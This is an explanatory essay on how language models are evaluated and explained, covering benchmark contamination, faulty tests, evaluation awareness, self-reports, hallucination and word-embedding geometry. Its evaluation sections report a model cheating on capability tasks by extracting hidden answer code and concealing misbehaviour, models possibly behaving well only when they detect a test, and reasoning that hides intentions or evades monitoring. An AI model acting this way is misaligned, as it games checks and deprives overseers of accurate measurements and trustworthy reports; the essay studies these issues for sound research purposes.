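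One reason was *contamination*, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data. OpenAI noticed signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One problem required the setting "edit_only", which wasn't in the problem's description. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced that setting.

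OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, with up to 15 rounds of questions per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only that problem's ID.

Outputs were enough to expose contamination here, but this method can't rule it out, because a model that can't recite an answer may still have learned something useful from seeing it. Searching the training data would be more direct, but outsiders can't do that for closed models.

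Hagendorff and colleagues report that earlier language models shared some human reasoning biases, which have largely disappeared from newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or the old psychology experiments used to test them may have been in their training data. To avoid testing models on material they were trained on, the team advises researchers to keep the structure of an experiment but change its wording, characters and order.

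New and private questions largely prevent contamination in future tests, but they can't show how much of an old score came from memory. Measuring that would require the training data or a second model trained without the test questions.

### Marking the answers

The second reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem, a solution could pass only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description mentioned only one.

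That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The last few points of progress would then be weak evidence of programming skill, and solving a faulty problem might be better evidence of contamination than of ability. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the problems it reviewed from those a model kept failing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

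More checking can find such faults, but it is expensive. Three experts had already reviewed each problem before the set came out. It is harder to decide how to score a model that gets the right result in a forbidden way.

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were over 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted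 such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Nobody disputes what the model did in these attempts, but to measure its ability, METR would need to know what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

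A better test can sometimes show whether a model could have reached an answer by the intended route. Anthropic found that a system of several Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached 11 answers by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Anthropic blocked those routes and ran the questions again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Long programming tasks take more work to repair in this way, and a model may find another loophole once the first is closed.

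### Tests that measure something else

Even a test with new questions and perfect marking may lack *construct validity*, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. A repaired SWE-bench would still consist of changes to 12 Python projects. A high score would show that a model is good at such changes, but not that it can design a new system or maintain one for years.

Psychological tests raise the same problem more sharply. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes. In a standard test, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The test-taker must say where the boy will look for it. Hagendorff and colleagues report that GPT-3 struggled with such tasks, while later models are increasingly reliable.

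But a model could also give the right answer by naming the first place the story mentions. To test for this shortcut, an experimenter can tell the same story with the boy watching his mother move the chocolate. The correct answer is now the drawer, and a model that still answers "cupboard" is not keeping track of what the boy knows. A model that answers both versions correctly isn't using this shortcut, though it may be using another.

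Better controls therefore improve construct validity, but they don't remove underdetermination.

Failures can also mislead. People who can add still make mistakes in easy sums, and Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion. A model may likewise fail because the prompt didn't bring out an ability it has. Just adding "Let's think step by step" to a question has improved some models' reasoning. It is therefore easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, which matters when the ability is dangerous.

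Barez and colleagues conclude that confirming that a model lacks an ability requires evidence from inside the model. But they acknowledge that accounts of mechanisms are often incomplete, so failing to find a mechanism for an ability, like failing to see the ability in the model's outputs, doesn't show that the model lacks it.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It could make safety tests in particular unreliable, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

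Published figures on evaluation awareness can measure a model's activations or its explicit comments. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's activations indicated it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Explicit comments about being tested were about 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more explicit awareness than in earlier models.

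None of these figures measures how often evaluation awareness changed what a model did. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but that this and other hints of it appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

An experimenter can try to measure the effect with another minimal pair, the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal a test. This works only if the version without the clues is convincing. If the model recognises both as tests, it will behave the same way in both, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that awareness makes no difference. The model's comments can't rule out this error, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

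More realistic tests would help, and so would watching how models behave in real use, which is also a study of outputs. But problems found in real use may already have done harm, and rare ones may take a long time to appear. Internal evidence therefore seems most useful for dealing with evaluation awareness, if researchers have interpreted the activations correctly.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR might be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional test before release can't show which has happened, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

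### Asking the model for its reasons

Researchers can also ask a model why it gave a particular reply. Hagendorff and colleagues are wary of self-reports because a model's answers to questions about its personality or morals change with the prompt. Such answers may describe the model in one setting but not in others.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-reports against a known standard. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they gave each of the five attributes a random weight between −100 and +100, which determined how much it counted for or against an option.

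Leaving aside the other three attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.2 for floor area, so its total is 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.2 = 46. Flat B scores 0.3 and 0.8, for a total of −14, so Macbeth chooses A.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, without showing them the weights. They then gave the models new choices and used statistics to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Finally, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

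| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' low correlations show that common sense about flats can't explain the later accuracy. The models also couldn't infer the weights by rereading their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. The researchers gave the models further training on half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled in them. With 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

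A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The reports therefore contain some information about the weights, but they are not accurate enough to accept without checking. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning the preferences may, as a side effect, have produced a tendency to describe them correctly.

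The researchers describe the weights as part of the models' internal processes, but estimated them from the models' choices. An accurate report can therefore show which considerations influenced a decision, but not how the network combined them.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This can be valuable evidence, as when GPT-5.2's reasoning about "edit_only" pointed to contamination. But Plunkett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what influenced the answer. For instance, if the correct answer in every worked example is option A, a model might pick A for the next question and then justify it with facts about the subject. Reasoning that leaves out a cause like this is called *unfaithful*. A model can also describe its method wrongly, as when one described adding numbers by the method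 taught in school while its internal circuit worked differently.

Experiments on outputs can expose some unfaithful reasoning. If moving the correct answers to option B changes the model's choice, their position affected that choice, even if position doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

The reliability of a model's written reasoning also depends on how the model was trained. If developers penalise a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training.

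Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers and others called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, Gizmodo reports. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would take the same approach further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

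## Explaining behaviour by the training objective

A tester can use outputs to distinguish two possible mechanisms only by thinking of a question on which the mechanisms would produce different outputs. For example, someone who gives GPT-4 a coded message to decode has no obvious reason to check whether it does better when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence, because a person who knows the code can decode an odd sentence just as well.

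In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy (who had earlier led the experiment with 100 copies of BERT), Yao and colleagues found questions like this by thinking about how the models had learned. They used the teleological approach, predicting a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve.

### From the training task to a list of likely errors

The approach starts by describing the training task, the kinds of text in the training data, and the architecture. The models McCoy's team studied were transformers trained mostly on internet text to predict the next word (*autoregression*).

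The next step is to ask what these push a model towards. Neural networks learn statistics, and here the task and the data make them learn how often sequences of words occur on the internet. From this the team derived three predictions about accuracy:

- It should be higher when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.
- It should be higher when the task is common on the internet.
- It should sometimes be higher when the prompt is a probable piece of text.

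These predictions are most informative for tasks where probability should not matter, such as reversing a list of words. The last step is to test them on problems that differ in probability but that a simple procedure would solve equally well.

McCoy and his co-authors compare the errors they expect from language models to human back pain. The basic body plan of mammals evolved for walking on four legs, and holding the spine upright strains it, which makes people prone to lower back pain. This weakness would puzzle someone who considered only how people walk today. Similarly, a model that learned to predict internet text may have odd weaknesses when people use it to decode messages.

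### Why a probable answer has an advantage

The team's main example is a cipher called rot-13, which people use online to hide spoilers. It moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" When a model decodes a message, it should choose the answer that is most probable given the prompt. Bayes' rule divides that probability into two parts:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

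P(answer), the *prior*, is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the prompt. P(prompt | answer), the *likelihood*, is how well the prompt fits that answer. Only one message fits a given piece of rot-13, so for a perfect decoder the likelihood of every wrong answer is zero, and the prior makes no difference. A trained model's estimates are rarely perfect, and if it gives some wrong answers a likelihood above zero, the prior helps decide between them and the right one.

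One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Changing one letter gives the more ordinary "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's prior makes "changed" 100 times as probable as "chanted", and that the coded text favours "chanted" by 20 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 100 by 20 gives odds of 1 to 5 on "chanted", so the model will probably answer "changed". If a better decoder finds that the same text favours "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of the correct answer, with the same prior.

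GPT-4 answered "changed". The researchers made a set of such messages by replacing one word in a probable sentence with an improbable word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one.

The formula also suggests that errors should be worst when a model has seen few examples of a task, because its likelihood estimates will be poor and the prior will dominate. When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities from a rare cipher that shifts each letter 10 places in the alphabet, it answered "To be or not to be, that is the question".

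Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it can't predict errors by itself. The prediction also assumes that models estimate which sentences are common more accurately than they estimate how well a coded text fits an answer. This is plausible for a system trained on a vast number of ordinary sentences and few ciphers, but only experiments can confirm it.

### The tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

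McCoy's team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, all of which developers have since replaced with much stronger models. The 11 tasks included ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and forming acronyms. For high-probability sentences the researchers used news articles. They made less probable versions by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones, and the least probable by then shuffling the words. Most conditions had 100 examples. GPT-4's results included these:

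| Task | What varied | Accuracy when more probable or common | Accuracy when less probable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Writing in rot-13 | The prompt | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |

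Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its versions differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In a large public collection of text, the researchers found 68 descriptions of the version that adds "way", 46 of the one that adds "ay", 26 for "yay" and 8 for "hay". The models tended to translate more accurately into the versions that were described more often, even though all the versions treat most words identically.

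GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages written in a shift cipher when the letters had moved by 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts online. For every other shift, it decoded fewer than 3%. A shift of 13 might also be easier because applying it twice returns each letter to where it started, so the same step both encodes and decodes. But that can't explain why GPT-4 could manage a shift of 3, which is common because Julius Caesar used it, and not a shift of 2.

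GPT-4's counting showed a similar pattern. According to Ku and colleagues, it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. The number 30 appears much more often than 29 in ordinary text.

The probability of the prompt had little or no effect on most tasks. McCoy and his co-authors had expected this, because networks can often handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, where the effect was large in all five models. A model can answer correctly on this task only if it has learned that person's birthday.

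Some comparisons fitted the predictions less well. The probability of the answer had no significant effect on Claude 3's accuracy on acronyms, and Gemini 1.0 failed on every cipher tested, so there was nothing to compare. Claude 3 also decoded some rare ciphers well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, although it was still better at rot-13.

The researchers claim only that some cases are *harder* for language models than others, not that the harder ones are impossible. For this reason they mostly used plain prompts, without techniques that raise scores. Prompting GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step made it much more accurate, but it still did better on common ciphers and probable answers. In informal trials, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did much better on the tasks.

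### What changed when OpenAI trained a model to reason

If the training objective shapes behaviour, changing the objective should change behaviour. Researchers could test this on OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems using a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1.

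The new model, o1, did much better overall, particularly on rare tasks such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained, which gave the researchers another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks compared, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

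On the original test sets, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. Task frequency may no longer have mattered, or the questions may have been too easy to show a difference. To test this, the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i". On these lists, o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, which is much rarer online. Similarly, its performance on ciphers that shift letters by 13 places and by 12 differed only when the hidden messages were less probable.

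o1 sometimes used different numbers of tokens on the common and rare versions of a task even when its accuracy was nearly the same. For acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but used far more tokens on the rare one. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, it used almost the same number for both versions.

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the effect survives in them. The nearest evidence is from *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), in which six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of it. The study did not test sensitivity to probability, but it shows why such a test would now need harder questions. The two Claude models made no errors in 500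 attempts under either setting, which leaves no difference in error rates between questions to measure.

### Why a text predictor states falsehoods

The same kind of reasoning can explain *hallucinations*, a more familiar failure in which a model produces plausible, confidently worded falsehoods. For example, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

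*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the pre-training objective and to how developers score models afterwards. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which argued that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

The derivation assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. It considers a set of plausible statements, of which some are valid (V) and the rest are errors (E). The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors. The researchers then turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones drawn from the same source as the training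 text and half of them errors picked at random. They prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures one kind of poor calibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it would accept and their frequency in real text.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has given a low probability to things that people write. If δ is small, the model's total probability for all the statements the classifier would reject must roughly match how often they occur. The valid ones can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, so the rest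 must go to errors.

For example, suppose a model has to name the birthdays of people who never appear in its training text, and cannot answer "I don't know". The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. With δ equal to zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

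Gradient descent on the training objective tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower its loss. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text. This is why Kalai and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable only in well-calibrated models that have had no training beyond pre-training.

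The researchers also estimate how often such errors should occur when facts follow no pattern. They use a method from Alan Turing that estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about the capitals of countries, which appear often.

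This explanation doesn't cover every hallucination. Models have often invented references, even though authors and publishers tend to mention a book or article in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the cause may be how neural networks represent such information, since a simple database of titles would be more reliable. They explain errors in counting letters similarly. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters awkward to count. These explanations depend on the architecture as well as the objective.

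### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could reduce hallucinations by teaching a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none.

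Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from guessing is p − L(1 − p), so guessing is better than abstaining only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average. With a penalty of 3, guessing would be better only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining.

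The 2026 paper adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it made the model more reliable.

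The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. When they did this, answering twice improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they had the model choose the better of its answers instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows that scoring can discourage developers from adopting a remedy, but not that scoring caused these models to guess. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI, where three of the four authors did this work, accepts in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The fourth author, Vempala, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

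### How much the objective explains

McCoy's team and Kalai's team both got their results by sending prompts and scoring the replies, without looking inside a model. They dispute which tests to run and how to score them, not the value of testing. McCoy's team contrasts its approach with tests that only check for what people want from a model. The team agrees that such tests answer important questions, but someone thinking only about what makes a model good at decoding messages would be unlikely to vary the probability of the hidden message. Knowing about training helped McCoy's team find a weakness that ordinary tests would probably have missed. This supports studying training in its own right, but gives no reason to rank it above output-level evaluation, which confirmed the weakness.

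Explanations in terms of purpose can also be too easy to invent. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who explained animals' features as adaptations without considering other causes. Critics call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots. McCoy's team cite Gould and Lewontin's paper as a caution, and don't expect a model's goals to explain all its properties. Without a test, the idea that Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.8 because of software version numbers is also a just-so story.

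The best protection is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The cipher prediction could have failed, because the researchers measured how common each cipher was in public text separately from the models' scores. It would have been wrong if GPT-4 had done as well with a shift of 2 places as with a shift of 3. The prediction that the probability of the prompt will *sometimes* matter is much harder to refute. So is the team's explanation of the o1 results, which attributes the improvement to training for reasoning and the remaining errors to next-word prediction. Almost any score between GPT-4's and a perfect one would have fitted it. It would be a stronger test to predict the size of the gap in advance.

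Next-word prediction may not be the only objective with these effects. McCoy's team expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any system that learns statistically to be better at common tasks. People also read probable sentences more easily and can do better on tasks they have practised. McCoy's team suspect that people are less affected than models, but they did not test people. Kalai and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that their analysis does not depend on predicting one word at a time. Both explanations therefore seem to concern learning the statistics of text in general. To isolate the effect of next-word prediction, researchers would need to train similar models on the same text with different objectives.

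The original tests also set post-training aside. McCoy's team looked at pre-training first because it was much longer, and they conjectured that this gave it more influence. But developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily to train models to reason. Kalai and his co-authors note that pre-trained models are often well calibrated, but that later training can change this. A prediction based on pre-training may therefore not hold for the finished product. After testing o1, McCoy's team concluded that a complete analysis must consider every kind of optimisation used to train a system.

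That makes the approach harder to apply, because it depends on knowing the training objectives. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so the researchers had to assume that it included a large amount of next-word prediction.

We can predict from the training objective alone that probable answers will have an advantage, but not which answers are probable. For example, next-word prediction does not in itself make a cipher that moves letters 3 places easier than one that moves them 2. That difference comes from the training text. Because GPT-4's training text is private, McCoy's team had to estimate probabilities with the older model GPT-2 and count ciphers in a public collection of text.

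## Explaining behaviour by the statistics of the training text

GPT-4 decoded common ciphers better than rare ones, but knowing how often each cipher appears doesn't explain how a model learns a pattern from its training text. That process is easiest to follow in *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words, because the programs that produce them are much simpler than language models. Researchers can use a table of word counts to work out what such a program will learn.

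### Words and the company they keep

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that a word's surroundings reveal a lot about its meaning. This idea, now called the *distributional hypothesis*, is that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Someone who reads that a "brindlecap" (an invented word) has gills, grows under oaks and can make people ill will guess that it is a kind of mushroom, without ever seeing one. The idea is close to structuralism, the view that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs.

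Raw counts are a poor measure of the company a word keeps, because "the" occurs near almost everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Suppose a program lists 1,000,000 pairs of neighbouring words from a text. "Ski" is the word in 1,000 of them, "snow" is the context in 2,000, and the two occur together in 40. By chance they would occur together in only 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. The actual count is 20 times as high, so the PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. Two words that occur together exactly as often as expected by chance have a PMI of zero.

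The program word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, learns word vectors without calculating PMI. It gives each word one vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, and each context word another. It then learns to distinguish real pairs from fake ones. For every real pair, it makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing context words at random, with common ones drawn more often. It scores a pair by multiplying the corresponding entries of the two vectors and adding up the results, which gives their *dot product*. A pair with score x has an estimated probability of 1/(1 + e^−x) of being real.

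In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that this training aims at a definite value for each score. As *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) explains, the best possible dot product is:

word vector · context vector = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, the 1,000 real pairs containing "ski" lead to 5,000 fake ones. "Snow" makes up 0.2% of all contexts, so about 10 of the fake pairs combine "ski" with "snow". The program processes this pair 40 times as real and about 10 times as fake, so its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 40/50, or 0.8. The score that gives 0.8 is ln 4 = ln 20 − ln 5, or about 1.39. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) derives the general formula the same way, by finding the score at which the objective stops improving.

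The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own value, but real vectors have far too few. Some target values are also unreachable, because two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, a problem that *Why So Down?* (2019) discusses. The program can therefore only approximate the target values, and the best approximation captures patterns that many words share. "Ski" and "sledge" occur near many of the same words, so they end up with similar vectors.

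### Why the months form a circle

Researchers have found that language models represent the months of the year as points arranged roughly in a circle, in calendar order. No one designed the models to do this. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. They start with a table that has a row and a column for every word, and in which the entry for words i and j is:

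M = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

This is close to PMI when two words appear together about as often as chance predicts. For "ski" and "snow" it gives 1.81, while PMI gives 3.0. It can never go below −2, so it avoids infinite values.

Any table like this is a sum of simpler patterns, called eigenvectors, each of which assigns one number to every word. Karkada and others had shown earlier that programs like word2vec learn the strongest of these patterns. If the program gives each word 100 numbers, those numbers correspond to the 100 strongest patterns.

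For the months, the table has a special symmetry. How often two months occur together depends mostly on the time between them, so January goes with March about as often as June goes with August. February's row is therefore January's row moved along by one place. When a table has this symmetry, its patterns are always waves. The strongest ones rise and fall once a year, and they come as a pair, a cosine and a sine. If January is month 0, month m gets these two numbers, apart from a constant:

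(cos(30° × m), sin(30° × m))

The months should lie in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, with ripples from weaker waves that rise and fall two or more times a year. Historical years don't repeat, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them. For American states, it predicts patterns that change slowly across the map. The predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the activations of a large language model.

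Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation by taking a Wikipedia table for 25,000 words and removing every entry that linked one month to another. The embeddings calculated from the altered table still put the months in a circle in the right order (the researchers left out May because it is also a verb). This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the months' order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

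The text contains the information behind the circle many times over, so someone who looked for the circle's source by deleting sentences that mention two months might wrongly conclude that the text had nothing to do with it. The deletion removed at most 144 of 625 million entries, and the team proved that, in an idealised model with many seasonal words, such a small change barely affects the strongest patterns.

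Other researchers have extended this approach. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies it to nested categories, assuming that two words occur together less often the further apart they are on a tree of meanings. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) covers symmetries other than the regular spacing of the calendar. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified version of next-token prediction instead of word2vec.

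In full language models, the predicted shapes closely match the observed ones, but the theory has not yet been proved for these models. Word embeddings give "May" the same vector in every sentence, but a language model can use the context to tell the month from the verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer, which their theory doesn't explain. Finding a circle is also not enough to determine how a model uses it, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed.

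### What a good predictor has to remember

A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ask what information about those tokens the model needs to keep. They use "embedding" to mean the activations from which the last part of the network calculates the next token's probabilities.

Suppose a coin with an unknown bias has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The order of the tosses is no help in predicting the next one, so a forecaster can forget everything except the two counts. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads is now (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. A summary like this is a *predictive sufficient statistic*, which means that it predicts the next item as well as the full record does:

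P(next item | everything so far) = P(next item | summary)

The last part of the network receives only the embedding, so the embedding of a model that predicts perfectly must contain such a summary. This argument is hard to dispute, but a complete copy of the text would also satisfy the equation, and a model could store the summary in a form that nobody can read.

In the first version of the article, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) tested what small transformers store. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles. The best summary of the points is a probability for each rectangle. They looked for these probabilities with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. The probe identified the right rectangle 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% of the time after 50.

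Another experiment used sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve. A probe on the embedding after the tenth number could recover that number and the statistics of the sequence so far, but it recovered the first nine numbers poorly. The model therefore seems to have kept a summary of the sequence rather than every number in it.

Nobody knows the perfect summary of an ordinary document, but its topic should be part of it. A text about a hurricane will probably contain "storm" and "winds", whatever the order of its sentences. If T stands for the possible topics, a predictor that ignores word order can use:

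P(next word | text so far) = sum over T of P(next word | T) × P(T | text so far)

Suppose a text is 90% likely to be about weather and 10% likely to be about sport. If "storm" makes up 1% of the words in weather texts and 0.01% in sports texts, the probability that the next word is "storm" is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.01%, or about 0.9%. Predicting the word well therefore requires a good estimate of the topic.

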